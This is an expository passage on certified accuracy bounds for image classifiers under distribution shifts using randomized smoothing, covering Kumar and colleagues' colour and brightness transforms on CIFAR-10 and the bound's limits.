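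For Gaussian noise and L2 distance, ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1. With σ = 0.5 and an average change of 0.25, accuracy can fall by at most 20 points, for example from 80% to 60%. If the attacker instead changes a quarter of the images by 1.0 each and leaves the rest alone, the average is still 0.25, but accuracy can fall by at most 17 points.

Kumar and colleagues apply the result to changes of colour, hue, brightness and saturation, adding the noise to the parameters of the change. For colour, they multiply the red, green and blue channels by separate factors and then divide by the largest value in the image. Unlike clipping, this division preserves the information needed to apply a second change. In their CIFAR-10 plots, the guaranteed accuracy stays reasonably close to what the noise-trained network achieves under small random shifts. They also use the theorem to show that a data owner can't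 fully protect pictures by adding small perturbations meant to make them useless for training, since a model trained with enough noise keeps a guaranteed accuracy on clean images.

Certifying the accuracy of a whole dataset takes about as many noisy copies as an ordinary certificate for one image, but the guarantee doesn't cover any particular image. An image that no colour change could have produced counts as infinitely far from its original, so a few pictures with a little sensor noise make the distance between the distributions infinite. Counting those pictures as errors fixes the bound if they are rare. If every picture has some sensor noise as well as a colour shift, the smoothing noise has to cover both.
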